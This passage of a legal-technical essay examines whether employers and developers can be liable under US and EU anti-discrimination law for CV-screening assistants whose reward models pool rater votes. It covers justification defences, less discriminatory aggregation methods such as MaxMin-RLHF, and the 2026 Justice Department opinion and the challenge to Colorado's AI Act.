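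*Feryn* is more relevant to enforcement than to who owes the duty. A director of Feryn, a company that fitted garage doors in Belgium, had said publicly that customers did not want immigrants in their homes and that he would not hire Moroccans. The national equality body sued, although no rejected applicant had complained. The Court of Justice held that EU law permits member states to allow such cases but does not require them to, and that penalties must be effective even without an identified victim. An applicant who never learns that software assessed her is unlikely to complain, so it is useful if an equality body can sue without her.

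*NH* (2020), a later case, concerned a lawyer who said on the radio that he would not hire gay people. The court required such a statement to have a more than hypothetical link to recruitment, and it considered the speaker's influence over recruitment. A model maker's published account of how it trained a chatbot would rarely have such a link.

### Equality bodies

Every member state has at least one equality body, a public institution that promotes equal treatment and helps victims of discrimination. Until recently EU law set few standards for them, and some could do little more than publish reports. Directives 2024/1499 and 2024/1500 gave member states until 19 June 2026 to strengthen them. The two directives differ mainly in the fields they cover, and 2024/1500 deals with sex discrimination at work.

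Equality bodies must now be independent and have adequate resources. They must be able to investigate suspected discrimination and issue an opinion or decision. They must also have effective rights to the information they need to investigate. National law determines whether a decision is binding. According to the preambles, member states should also equip these bodies to deal with automated systems.

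Every equality body must be able to submit observations in court. Member states must also give it at least one further power: to sue on behalf of victims, to join a case in their support, or to sue in its own name in the public interest. A state can therefore comply without allowing a case like *Feryn*. If it does allow one, the equality body may be the claimant best placed to question a training choice, because it can investigate first and need not wait for a rejected applicant to work out what happened. It still needs a defendant bound by national discrimination law, which in most countries is likely to be the employer.

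## Justification and less discriminatory ways to combine judgements

Suppose the rejected applicant has found a defendant whom the law binds, and has shown that the assistant advances 40% of white applicants and 24% of Black applicants. She can still lose, because both the United States and the EU allow the defendant to justify the disparity. The court may then consider whether the defendant could have met the same need in a less harmful way, and the aggregation rule is most likely to matter at this stage. A judge who would never treat vote-pooling as a practice in its own right could still ask whether an assistant trained on the same votes, combined differently, would have rejected fewer Black applicants.

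### Business necessity

Title VII requires the employer to show that its practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". Judge Mansmann read this strictly in *Catherine Natsu Lanning v. Southeastern Pennsylvania Transportation Authority* (1999). Philadelphia's transit police required applicants to run 1.5 miles in 12 minutes, and almost 60% of the men but only about 12% of the women passed. Mansmann held that a discriminatory cut-off must measure the minimum qualifications for doing the job successfully. The transit authority later produced evidence that met this test, and won. Other appeals courts have accepted a reasonable correlation between scores and performance.

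The federal government has changed its position on this question. In 1999 the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition* urged the Supreme Court not to review Mansmann's ruling. According to the law firm Husch Blackwell, the Office of Legal Counsel's June 2026 opinion instead treats selection procedures as "presumptively job-related", a standard that former EEOC leaders object to. The opinion also finds that the validation studies required by the Uniform Guidelines "radically deviate" from what the statute demands, according to an analysis on Mondaq, a legal news site. On that view almost any CV screening tool would pass, though judges are free to disagree.

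An employer defending the CV assistant would want evidence that the people it scores highly later do well as trainees. Raters judged how good an assessment looked, and nobody checked how the sample applicants later did in a job, so the raters' approval can't replace that evidence. The words "the position in question" are also hard to apply to a tool that a developer trained once and sold for every kind of vacancy.

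A developer would much rather defend the use of human preferences in general than its own way of pooling them. Nobody can write down a formula for a good assessment of a CV, so asking people is an obvious method. Counting every vote equally is harder to defend, because it is often a default that nobody recorded a reason for. But most lawyers would have the applicant challenge the employer's use of the assistant, and the employer would then only have to show that the scores relate to the job, not defend each step of the training.

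The plaintiff can raise the pooling of judgements in her reply. Under Title VII she can still win by showing an "alternative employment practice" that the employer refuses to adopt, and an assistant trained with a different aggregation rule could be one. An employer that bought the assistant might answer that it cannot retrain it and never refused an alternative. That answer has some force, but an employer can ask its vendor for a different version or buy from another vendor. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2016), police officers who had lost their jobs over hair tests for drugs proposed that the city follow a positive result with a series of random urine tests. A federal appeals court held that a fact-finder could conclude that the city had refused this alternative, and sent the case back.

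### Appropriate and necessary means

The EU test comes from *Bilka-Kaufhaus* (1986). A German department store kept part-time staff out of its pension scheme unless they had worked full time for 15 years out of 20, and most part-timers were women. The store said it wanted fewer part-timers because they tended to refuse to work late afternoons and Saturdays. The EU Court of Justice held that the exclusion was lawful only if it met a real need of the business and was appropriate and necessary for meeting it. The directives now use similar wording, requiring the defendant to have a legitimate aim and to pursue it by appropriate and necessary means.

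The defendant has to prove all of this, including that no milder measure would have worked. An applicant in the EU therefore has a large practical advantage over an American applicant, because she does not need to build a second assistant to show what was possible. Competitors' behaviour can also help her. In *CHEZ*, which concerned electricity meters placed six metres up, the Bulgarian equality body pointed out that other electricity companies had given up the practice and fought tampering by other means. Similarly, if rival developers keep every rating or weight their raters, a developer will find it harder to argue that a simple pool of votes is necessary.

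*CHEZ* also requires courts to weigh interests in a way that US law does not. Even if nothing else would have stopped the tampering, the national court had to consider whether the harm to residents was disproportionate to the aim. The Court of Justice also held in *Hill and Stapleton* (1998) that an employer cannot justify discrimination solely on the ground that avoiding it would cost more.

One precedent that helps developers is *Cadman* (2006), in which the same court held that an employer who pays more for long service does not normally have to justify that criterion for each job, since experience usually improves people's work, unless a worker raises serious doubts. A developer could argue for similar treatment of human feedback, which much of the industry uses. That argument would be harder to make for counting votes equally, especially once someone had shown that another way of counting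 narrows the disparity.

### "We measured what most users want"

A developer's most natural defence is that it gave users the style they preferred. Businesses with more conventional products have tried the same defence for decades, mostly without success.

In *Diaz v. Pan American World Airways* (1971), an intentional discrimination case, the airline hired only women as cabin attendants and had evidence that passengers preferred them. A federal appeals court held that customers' preferences could justify the policy only if the airline could not otherwise perform its primary function of transporting people safely. *Bradley v. Pizzaco of Nebraska* (1993) is closer to the CV assistant because it concerned disparate impact and the company relied on a survey. Domino's banned its delivery staff from having beards, which excluded many Black men with a skin condition that makes shaving painful. The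 survey found that up to 20% of customers would react badly to a bearded delivery man. The appeals court did not accept this as a business justification, since a beard does not affect anyone's ability to make or deliver pizza.

Even in an opinion hostile to disparate impact, the Office of Legal Counsel wrote that basing employment decisions on the racial preferences of customers or co-workers is intentional race discrimination.

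The EU cases are partly consistent with this. The employer in *Feryn* blamed customers for its refusal to hire Moroccans. In *Bougnaoui* (2017), a French IT company dismissed an engineer after a client complained about her headscarf. The Court of Justice held that a client's wish not to deal with a woman in a headscarf could not be a genuine occupational requirement. But in *WABE* (2021), a case about a ban on religious symbols at a German childcare company, the court accepted that an employer pursuing neutrality may take account of users' legitimate wishes, including those of parents. It distinguished these wishes from the customer demands in *Feryn* and *Bougnaoui*.

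The defence depends on why the raters preferred style X. If they chose it because it is clearer, or catches real gaps in a CV, the developer has a legitimate aim but may still have to show that no less discriminatory method would achieve it. If they chose it because it marks down writing that sounds Black to them, the developer is in roughly the position of Pan Am or Feryn. A vote records only which assessment a rater picked, so a developer that never asked for reasons has little evidence on either point. The raters were also paid contractors, not the employers who use the assistant.

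Ordinary training also doesn't always produce a reward model that reflects what most raters want. Micha tested it against two basic requirements from voting theory. The first requires the reward model to prefer answer a to answer b if every rater does. The second requires it to produce a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if such a ranking is available. For linear reward functions, which score an answer by adding up weighted features, the standard Bradley-Terry method fails both. Micha describes another rule, "leximax Copeland", that meets both by ranking answers mainly by how many head-to-head contests they win. Large neural networks are less constrained than linear functions, and Xiao and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion under different assumptions. Still, a developer that relies on majority opinion should probably check that its reward model follows it.

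### Candidate alternatives

The applicant needs a specific alternative supported by evidence. Researchers have proposed several alternatives, which require different information about the raters.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, start by proving that a single reward model must misrepresent a group with distinctive tastes. The distance between the pooled reward parameters φ\* and those that fit group u has a lower bound:

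$$\lVert \phi^* - \phi_u^* \rVert \ge \frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta_u)}{4D}$$

Here η is the group's share of the feedback, ε measures how far its preferences differ from those of other groups, and D is an upper limit on the size of the features. With only two groups, ε is the same for both, so in the CV example group B, with 20% of the raters, has a bound four times that of group A.

Their remedy has two stages. First, an algorithm assigns each rater to whichever of several reward models best explains that rater's votes, refits the models, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The language model then trains in rounds. In each round, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest expected reward and adjusts the language model to raise that reward. The researchers tested this with raters simulated by GPT-4, who differed over things like how technical or friendly an answer should be. The table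 shows how often a single pooled reward model matched each group's preferences as the groups became less equal in size.

| Ratio of majority to minority raters | Agreement with majority | Agreement with minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

The pooled model does worse than chance for the minority even at a ratio of two to one. In the final comparison on the same pair of groups, the minority's judge preferred the MaxMin model's answers to those of the starting model 60% of the time, against 45% for a model trained on votes pooled at ten to one. The majority did no worse with the MaxMin model, at 57.5% against 55.1% for the pooled one. The test had only 50 prompts, so differences of a few points mean little.

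This looks attractive to an employer because nobody has to record a rater's race. But the groups that emerge may have nothing to do with race, and the method protects the worst-off raters rather than applicants. A defendant's expert would also quickly find a technical weakness. Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero, so which group counts as worst off depends on where the developer sets zero for each group. In the CV example, the separate reward gaps are 0.85 in favour of X for group A and 2.20 in favour of Y for group B. Ignoring the drift penalty, the max-min rule picks X in 28% of assessments if each group's favourite style scores zero, 50% if each group's average does, and 72% if each group's less favoured style does.

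Group Robust Preference Optimization, a later variation on this idea that Ramesh and colleagues published in 2024, drops the separate reward models. It requires group labels because it gives more weight during training to whichever group the language model performs worst for.

*Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2026) keeps the votes as they are but changes the reward model's training objective. It adds a penalty whenever the model predicts the preferred answer more confidently for one demographic group than for another, and the penalty grows until the difference falls within a set tolerance. One version compares whole groups, another compares them separately among correct and incorrect predictions, and a third compares only people who share some permitted characteristic, such as education.

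The researchers trained three small models on PRISM, a preference dataset that records raters' demographics, and tested them on questions such as whether Alice or Bob is better at maths, where the right answer is that nobody can tell. On Google's Gemma 2, the whole-group version cut the bias score from 14.73 to 6.81, while accuracy on these questions fell from 63.9% to 63.2%. The bias score fell less on the other two models, from 11.91 to 9.15 and from 11.44 to 9.11.

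The comparison is less helpful to a claimant than it seems, because Choi and colleagues measured against the original language model, and some of the improvement could come simply from training on PRISM. A court would want a comparison with an ordinary reward model trained on the same votes. The paper's proof that fairness carries over to the finished model shows only that the result will be no less fair than under ordinary training, within a margin. Predicting votes equally well across rater groups also differs from selecting applicants at equal rates. In the CV example, a reward model that gives X a probability q of winning agrees with group A's votes at a rate of 0.3 + 0.4q and with group B's at 0.9 − 0.8q. These rates are equal only when q is 0.5, so a strict constraint on rater groups would give the two styles an equal chance of winning.

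Training a separate reward model for each group, as Gopinadh and colleagues do in their simulation, avoids the compromise, but someone has to choose which model to use when the assistant reads a real CV. Personalised reward models would reflect the recruiter's preferences rather than the applicant's.

The cheapest option to try is giving raters better instructions. A developer could tell them to judge an assessment on the skills and experience it identifies, and to ignore dialect unless the job calls for a particular style of writing. If this lowered group A's preference for X from 70% to 50% and left group B's at 10%, the pooled share preferring X would become 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 42%. The reward gap would move from 0.32 in favour of X to 0.32 in favour of Y, with every vote still counting equally. Whether instructions would work that well is uncertain. The closest evidence is old and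 comes from content moderation. Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that people were less likely to label tweets in African American English offensive after researchers drew attention to the dialect. The developer would have to collect new votes, but would need no demographic data.

None of these studies measured hiring. US courts reject speculative alternatives, so the applicant would probably need someone to retrain the assistant and count which applicants get through.

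### Whether a slightly worse predictor is good enough

Suppose, again with invented figures, that her expert does this and gives each group of raters equal weight. (Whether such weighting is lawful is a separate problem.) The new version advances 39% of white applicants and 36% of Black applicants. The ratio is 0.92, and the gap of 0.6 standard deviations could easily be due to chance. But the scores predict job performance slightly less well. Among 200 past trainees, their correlation with supervisors' later ratings drops from 0.30 to 0.28.

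The statute gives little guidance on how well an alternative must perform. In *Wards Cove* the US Supreme Court required alternatives to be "equally effective". Congress rejected that ruling in 1991, but it did not write its own definition and told courts to apply the law as it stood on 4 June 1989, the day before the decision. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that the law on that day was unclear, and they infer that an alternative need not perform identically and may cost something. Some courts still say "equally effective" or "equally valid", while the EEOC suggested "comparably effective" in 2023. In credit, *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) finds regulators using "equally effective", "approximately equally effective" and "serve the same purpose with less discriminatory effect".

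Under the strictest wording, the employer might win because of the drop from 0.30 to 0.28, but its argument would be weak, since with 200 trainees chance alone could easily produce that difference. Under the looser wordings, the applicant should win. In the EU, the employer would have to persuade the court that it needed the extra 0.02.

Black and colleagues describe a dispute over Upstart, a US company that uses machine learning to assess borrowers. Upstart agreed to let an independent monitor examine its model, which approved Black applicants significantly less often than white ones. The monitor tried every subset of the model's inputs and adjusted its settings. It counted an alternative as good enough if it performed within the margin of uncertainty around the performance of Upstart's model, reasoning that Upstart already tolerated that much imprecision. Several alternatives with smaller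 disparities qualified. Upstart declined the recommended approach, saying it would unacceptably compromise accuracy. After almost two years of voluntary cooperation, the two sides had no agreed way to resolve the disagreement.

A judge would settle this in a lawsuit, since disparate impact claims under Title VII carry no right to a jury. The judge would first have to decide what the assistant is supposed to be good at. This matters a great deal for reward models because developers usually report accuracy as agreement with the raters. If that means agreement with the pooled votes, every other aggregation rule is less accurate by definition. In the example, a reward model that prefers X agrees with 58% of the pooled votes and one that prefers Y agrees with 42%, regardless of which model picks better trainees. Black and colleagues argue that courts should make a company justify its measure of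 performance instead of deferring to it. That seems right, and the need is greater here than in lending, where both sides can at least use repayment as the outcome to predict.

### Many models, equally accurate

For most prediction problems, developers could build many models that are about equally accurate but make mistakes about different people, which is known as model multiplicity. For example, two lending models can each be right about 80% of borrowers while one approves far fewer women. So unless a developer happened to build the fairest one, an equally accurate model with a smaller disparity probably exists.

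Very small changes in training can affect a model's fairness while barely changing its accuracy. *Your fairness may vary* (2021) trained language models to detect toxic text and changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights of the final layers and the order of the training examples. For one model, accuracy stayed between 79 and 80%, while a measure of unequal error rates across religious groups ranged from 0.11 to 0.30. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) concludes from a theoretical analysis that a model chosen for accuracy alone is very unlikely to be among the fairer ones.

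Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024), in *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, looked for such models directly. They took existing models on three consumer finance datasets and had a computer search for the linear model with the smallest gap between groups in how often it turns away people who would repay. The new model also had to match the old one, or very nearly, on two kinds of error: rejecting good borrowers and accepting bad ones. They ran 18 audits, varying the dataset, the type of model and the market conditions, and found an alternative every time. In one, the gap fell from 13.9 to 3.3 percentage points and both error rates improved slightly. On data that the search had not used, the gains held up in 15 of the 18. (One of the datasets compares people with long and short credit histories, which is not a protected characteristic.)

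*Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) urges some caution about what multiplicity proves. It found that averaging the predictions of many models, instead of picking one, removed much of the unfairness reported for individual models and improved accuracy. Some measured disparities may therefore result from chance in a single training run. This weakens the claim that a method is biased, but averaging is also a less discriminatory alternative that an employer or developer can use.

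### Is there a duty to search?

Black and colleagues want the defendant to search for less discriminatory alternatives. They see little sense in the usual rule that the claimant must produce the alternative when she has neither the data nor the model and the developer already tests variations every day. They argue that an employer cannot call a model "necessary" if it could, with reasonable effort, have found an equally good one with less disparate impact. A defendant would therefore have to show that it had searched as part of its justification, and the claimant could still propose an alternative it had missed.

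Black and colleagues find some support in older law for a duty to look for less discriminatory alternatives. In *Robinson v. Lorillard* (1971), a federal appeals court required the employer to show that no acceptable alternative existed, and held that avoiding some administrative expense was no excuse. As late as 2006, another appeals court included alternatives in the employer's burden in *EEOC v. Dial Corp.*, a case about a strength test at a sausage factory where the share of women among new hires had fallen from 46% to 15%. The Uniform Guidelines also tell employers to look for alternatives when they validate a test. But the 1991 Act places the burden of demonstrating an alternative on the claimant, and the Guidelines may not remain in force through the winter. The three agencies that Black and colleagues hoped would adopt their proposal, the EEOC, the CFPB and HUD, are all retreating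 from disparate impact. For now, there is a good argument for the duty, but US courts can't be counted on to impose it on employers.

It is also hard to tell whether a proposed model is a real alternative. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, show that measured results cannot settle the question. Developers normally test a model on held-out data, which was not used in training, but by the time of a trial both sides have seen all the data, so none is still held out. A claimant could then propose a rule that selects everyone in the old records who turned out well and every recent applicant. The rule would have perfect accuracy on the first group and no disparity on the second, but would be useless for future applicants. More plausible models can have the same fault to a lesser degree, and no formula separates them from sound alternatives.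 Laufer and colleagues conclude that a court must ask whether an alternative could *reasonably* be expected to perform as well in future, for example by being suspicious of a very complex model that narrowly beats a simple one.

They are less persuaded by the defence that accuracy makes disparity unavoidable. Imagine that 200 of the 500 white applicants and 45 of the 125 Black applicants would do well as trainees. A perfect assistant would advance exactly those people, which is 40% of the white applicants and 36% of the Black applicants. Advancing five more Black applicants would equalise the rates, but those five would come from the 380 applicants who would not do well. The researchers' measure subtracts the share of unsuitable people advanced from the share of suitable people advanced, so performance would drop from 1 to 0.987. Any real assistant performs far below that, so in principle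 there is a version with equal rates and no loss of performance. However, Laufer and colleagues prove that finding the least discriminatory model can be computationally intractable, although a firm with full information could get close.

Their own searches had mixed results. They sampled up to 100 retrained models at a time and kept the one with the smallest disparity on a separate evaluation set. On an income-prediction dataset, this reduced disparity on new data by 0.6 to 4.5 percentage points, depending on the method, while some versions performed better and others worse. On a much smaller German credit dataset, the reductions were not statistically significant. They also often rejected the model that later proved fairest, so they warn against punishing a firm merely because it once considered and rejected a better one.

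A firm also needs to know when it may stop searching for a less discriminatory model. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) proposes that it keep retraining until the expected reduction in disparity from one more model is worth less than the cost of training it. The paper also gives a statistical bound on that reduction, which the firm could show to a court. On credit and housing data, the gains became tiny after about 60 models, and sometimes after fewer than ten. In practice, firms' search methods vary widely, according to Upturn's *The Fair Lending Model*, which is based on 35 interviews across the lending industry.

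Nearly all of this research concerns models that take little compute to retrain, and Black and colleagues rely on that when they call the burden modest. Sixty runs of reinforcement learning on a large language model would not be a modest burden. Scholars also tend to hold the target fixed and look for a fairer way to predict it, whereas changing the aggregation rule changes the target. Black and colleagues give one example of changing the target. Researchers working with US tax records reduced disparities, without new data, by having a model predict how much money an audit would recover instead of whether the taxpayer had underpaid.

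The first stage of a search over aggregation rules could be similarly inexpensive. If the developer kept a record of who cast each vote, it could fit a handful of reward models to the same votes, combining the votes differently for each model by pooling, averaging or weighting them. It could then compare how each model scores sample assessments of Black and white applicants, and only the two or three most promising would need to go through full training. A developer that kept only the majority's answer for each pair cannot make this initial comparison.

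## When correcting a disparity may itself be discrimination

In the invented example, the applicant's expert brought the selection rates to 39% and 36% by giving Black raters, who are 20% of the pool, half of the total weight. As a result, 15 more Black applicants and five fewer white applicants get through than with the original assistant. A white applicant who lost his place could then sue, arguing that the developer tuned the system to produce a racial result and so treated him worse because of his race.

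His chances depend mostly on how the developer made the correction. The options differ in where a person's race or sex comes in.

| Correction | Where group membership comes in | Who might complain |
|---|---|---|
| Audit results by group | Only in the comparison of outcomes | Nobody obvious |
| Rewrite the raters' guidelines | Only in the reason for rewriting them | Applicants who did better before |
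| Recruit raters by race or sex | In the choice of whom to pay | Raters whom the developer turned away |
| Weight votes by group | In how much each rater's vote counts | Applicants who lose out, perhaps raters |
| Adjust scores by group | In each applicant's own score | Applicants who got no adjustment |

### *Ricci* and the moment of design

In 2003, New Haven firefighters took the written and oral promotion exams whose weighting Michael Briscoe later challenged. On the lieutenant's exam, 58% of white candidates, 32% of Black candidates and 20% of Hispanic candidates passed, and all ten people eligible for immediate promotion were white. The city discarded the results because it feared a disparate impact suit. Seventeen white firefighters and one Hispanic firefighter then sued.

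In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the US Supreme Court held by five votes to four that New Haven engaged in disparate treatment when it discarded test results because of their racial pattern. An employer may do this only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" for thinking it would otherwise lose a disparate impact case, and the city lacked one. But Justice Kennedy added that Title VII does not stop an employer from considering, before it gives a test, how to design it to give everyone a fair opportunity regardless of race. The timing matters because candidates who have studied for a test and passed it have a stake in the result that future candidates lack.

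A developer trains a reward model before anyone applies, so the training looks like design. That changes once an employer has used the assistant to screen applicants. If the employer rescreened last month's applicants with a reweighted version and withdrew some interview invitations, it would be doing much the same thing as New Haven. Using the new version for next year's applicants is much safer.

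Two smaller details in *Ricci*, about how the exams were designed and weighted, matter for reward models. The consultants who wrote the exams had oversampled minority firefighters when they researched the job, so that the questions would not unintentionally favour white candidates, and two of the three assessors on every oral panel were from minorities. Kennedy described these choices without criticism, although nobody had challenged them. But he thought that if the city had raised the oral exam's weight from 40% to 70% once it knew the scores, it could well have violated Title VII's ban on altering test results based on race.

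### Adjusting scores and weighting votes

Congress added that ban, section 2000e-2(l), in 1991. State employment offices had been converting scores on a federal aptitude test into percentiles within each racial group, so two applicants with the same reported score could have answered quite different numbers of questions correctly. The section forbids employers to adjust scores, use different cut-offs or "otherwise alter the results" of employment tests because of race, sex, religion or national origin. It has no exception for good motives. Adding five points to every Black applicant's score would plainly violate it if a court treats the assistant as a test.

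Weighting the raters' votes is a harder case, because the reweighted assistant scores every CV in the same way, whatever the applicant's race. The best precedent for the developer is *Hayden v. County of Nassau* (1999). After more than 25,000 people took a police entrance exam with 25 sections, the county counted only nine of the sections, partly to reduce the disparity between groups. A federal appeals court upheld this, reasoning that the county had scored everyone identically and that wanting to reduce the harm to Black applicants was not the same as intending to harm white ones. But *Hayden* is older than *Ricci* and is in tension with Kennedy's remark about weights.

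The weights also treat the raters themselves differently. In the example, each Black rater's vote counts four times as much as anyone else's. The other raters lose nothing tangible if the pay is the same, but a plaintiff's lawyer would repeatedly remind a jury of the fourfold difference.

*Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), known as *SFFA*, makes that number riskier. The Supreme Court held that Harvard and the University of North Carolina had unlawfully used race in admissions. The decision applies the Constitution and Title VI, so it directly governs public bodies and recipients of federal funds, but not every private employer. Much of the reasoning would still carry over to private employers. The Court said that preferring some applicants in a zero-sum process necessarily disadvantages others, and it objected to assuming that people of one race share a viewpoint.

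The developer could answer that it measured the difference in viewpoint (10% against 70%) rather than assuming it. Its position would be stronger if it weighted votes by something more relevant than race, such as whether a rater understands African American Language. Race would then be part of only the developer's motive.

The unanimous 2025 ruling in *Ames* held that majority-group claimants need no extra evidence. Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, had said that an Ohio agency passed her over and demoted her in favour of gay colleagues. The ruling does not make reweighting discriminatory, but our white applicant would need no more evidence than a Black applicant to support a claim.

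### Choosing raters by race or sex

Many raters are contractors. Title VII generally does not protect contractors, but Section 1981, an 1866 statute that bars racial discrimination in contracting, does. White claimants can also use it if they show that they would have got the contract but for their race. Section 1981 does not cover sex discrimination, so if a developer rejected a man as a freelance rater in favour of a woman, he would have to rely on state law.

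In *American Alliance for Equal Rights v. Fearless Fund* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked a competition that offered $20,000 grants only to businesses owned by Black women. The court held that the competition was a contract and that excluding applicants of other races probably violated section 1981. A rating project open only to Black contractors looks very similar. A mixed pool with a target for each group is closer to New Haven's oral panels, but a rater rejected because his group's places were full could make the same complaint.

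Where raters are employees, Title VII sometimes lets an employer hire by sex, religion or national origin if the job truly requires it, but it makes no such exception for race. The sensible course is to recruit for the knowledge the project needs, which is also more accurate than using race as a proxy for it. If the project needs speakers of a dialect, a white rater who grew up speaking it would qualify and a Black rater who had never spoken it would not.

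### Is race-aware design discrimination at all?

Pauline Kim argues in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) that the first question should be whether a designer who takes race into account has treated anyone worse. Many scholars start instead by asking whether affirmative action doctrine can excuse the designer. In her view, if a designer finds that the training data describe Black workers poorly and collects better data, no white applicant has suffered discrimination, so there is nothing to excuse. Kim had earlier disputed a suggestion in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), by Joshua Kroll and colleagues, that *Ricci* might prevent a company from correcting an algorithm after finding that it discriminates. She reads *Ricci* as a case about taking something away from identifiable people, which leaves employers free to revise a model for future use.

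Richard Primus, a constitutional scholar, described a similar "visible-victims" reading of *Ricci* in *The Future of Disparate Impact* (2010). Under this reading, New Haven's mistake was to correct the disparity in a way that harmed particular firefighters, who could point to what they had lost. A developer that changes its guidelines before training creates no such victims. Primus also described a broader reading, under which any action taken to change a racial outcome is suspect, and he did not think *Ricci* settled which reading was correct.

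Deborah Hellman's *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020) argues that the law does not forbid every use of racial classifications, and that an algorithm might lawfully use race to decide which other facts are informative about a person. Suppose a career break predicts poor performance in one racial group but has no predictive value in another. A model that accounted for this difference would be more accurate for both groups. In hiring, though, it would also make an applicant's score depend on race, and section 2000e-2(l) is a serious obstacle to that.

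Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang warn in *Affirmative Algorithms* (2020) that courts are likely to treat many technical fairness methods as affirmative action. They point out that the university admissions cases had rejected fixed numerical weights for race even before *SFFA*. They rely instead on government contracting cases, which allow numerical remedies when a public body has evidence of its own past discrimination and tailors the remedy to that discrimination. A company that trains reward models will rarely have such evidence.

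Kim seems right about audits and guidelines. Weighting votes by race is much closer to what Ho and Xiang had in mind, and the law has moved in the direction they feared.

### The Justice Department's opinion of 9 June 2026

*Ricci* did not decide whether disparate impact law is constitutional. Justice Scalia wrote separately that the Court had only postponed the question. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), which the chair of the EEOC requested, now gives the executive branch's answer.

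The argument starts from the rule that the government may neither discriminate by race nor push others into doing so. Nearly every hiring criterion disadvantages some group. If employers are liable for effects alone, they will protect themselves by making race-based decisions, as New Haven did. To keep Title VII constitutional, the Office of Legal Counsel reads disparate impact as a way to "smoke out" hidden intent, so an employer is liable for a disparity only when the disparity strongly suggests that the employer meant to discriminate. This reading follows *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court read part of the Voting Rights Act the same way.

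Three limits follow, and each would hurt a claim about training.

- The employer need only show that its practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose.
- The claimant must allege facts showing that the particular practice caused the disparity, even in her first filing. She would have to do so before seeing a single record of how the developer pooled the votes.
- The claimant must prove that an alternative works "just as well", counting its cost. If cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, she loses. In the example, the drop in correlation from 0.30 to 0.28 and the price of retraining would probably be enough.

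The Office of Legal Counsel's reasoning has some weak points. In *Griggs*, the lower courts found that Duke Power did not intend to discriminate, but the company still lost. The Office replies that there was at least a serious risk of discriminatory intent, but the Supreme Court did not rely on that. When the Office quotes the statute on alternatives, it inserts the words "an equally effective" in square brackets. Those words come from *Wards Cove*, the ruling that Congress rejected in 1991.

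The opinion also claims, much more broadly, that even a neutral step is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter racial balance. Taken literally, this would make it unlawful to rewrite raters' guidelines to narrow a disparity. The claim is hard to reconcile with Title VII, under which an employer can be held liable for refusing an alternative with less disparate impact. The Office of Legal Counsel cites *Callais* and a dissent by Justice Alito from the Supreme Court's refusal to hear a challenge to a school's race-neutral admissions policy, which the lower court had upheld.

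The Justice Department also condemned the EEOC's guidelines on affirmative action, which had let employers use race-conscious measures to respond to an actual or likely disparity. The blog that carries Sullivan & Cromwell's *DOJ Issues Opinion on Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026) reported the rescission of those guidelines on 2 July. Two Supreme Court decisions, *Weber* (1979) and *Johnson* (1987), still allow some voluntary affirmative action by employers, and lower courts must follow them until the Supreme Court overrules them.

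Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* notes that the opinion binds only the EEOC and is neither a judicial finding nor a change in legislation. The Office of Legal Counsel expressly excluded age discrimination from the opinion because the Constitution does not treat age like race. This exclusion matters in practice because the largest group of claimants against Workday is suing over age.

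Former EEOC leaders objected to the opinion, while the conservative Center for Equal Opportunity praised it for disabling what the group regards as a weapon of identity politics, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). Legal scholars and lawyers told the outlet that the opinion lays the groundwork for asking the Supreme Court to reconsider *Griggs*. Labour economists and lawyers advised employers to keep testing for disparities, because private claimants and states can still sue. Auditing by group therefore remains the least risky correction, though an audit also creates evidence that a claimant can later demand.

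### Colorado's duty of care, and xAI's challenge

The theory that preventing disparate impact forces companies to discriminate had already reached a court in Colorado. The state's 2024 AI Act, Senate Bill 24-205, would have required developers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of "algorithmic discrimination", defined as unlawful differential treatment *or impact*. Developers would also have had to document how they had examined their training data for bias and report discrimination risks to the attorney general, with penalties of $20,000 per violation. A developer could have breached the duty of care through careless training before any employer rejected anyone, so the Act would have come much closer than Title VII does to regulating the choice of aggregation rule directly.

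Governor Jared Polis signed the Act reluctantly, complaining that it regulated results regardless of intent, and legislators postponed its effective date to 30 June 2026. On 9 April 2026, xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, asked a federal court to block the Act. xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) argued that the Act violated freedom of speech, regulated conduct outside Colorado, was too vague and denied equal protection.

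The federal government joined the case on 24 April. According to the National Law Review, this was its first attempt to invalidate a state AI law under the president's December 2025 order on the subject. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* (2026) describes two equal protection claims. The first is that the Act compelled discrimination, because a developer facing liability for "statistics alone" would have to engineer its model by race and sex, which would disadvantage other groups wherever places are limited. The second concerns an exemption for using AI to expand a pool of applicants or customers to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination. The Justice Department (2026) treats this exemption as permission to discriminate.

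The first claim overstates what the Act required. The Act covered only *unlawful* impact, and under established doctrine a disparity is lawful if the employer can justify it. Reasonable care also does not require weighting anything by race, since a developer could rewrite its guidelines or test several neutral ways of pooling votes. The second claim is stronger because the exemption did favour certain purposes, although widening a pool of applicants is very different from choosing among them by race.

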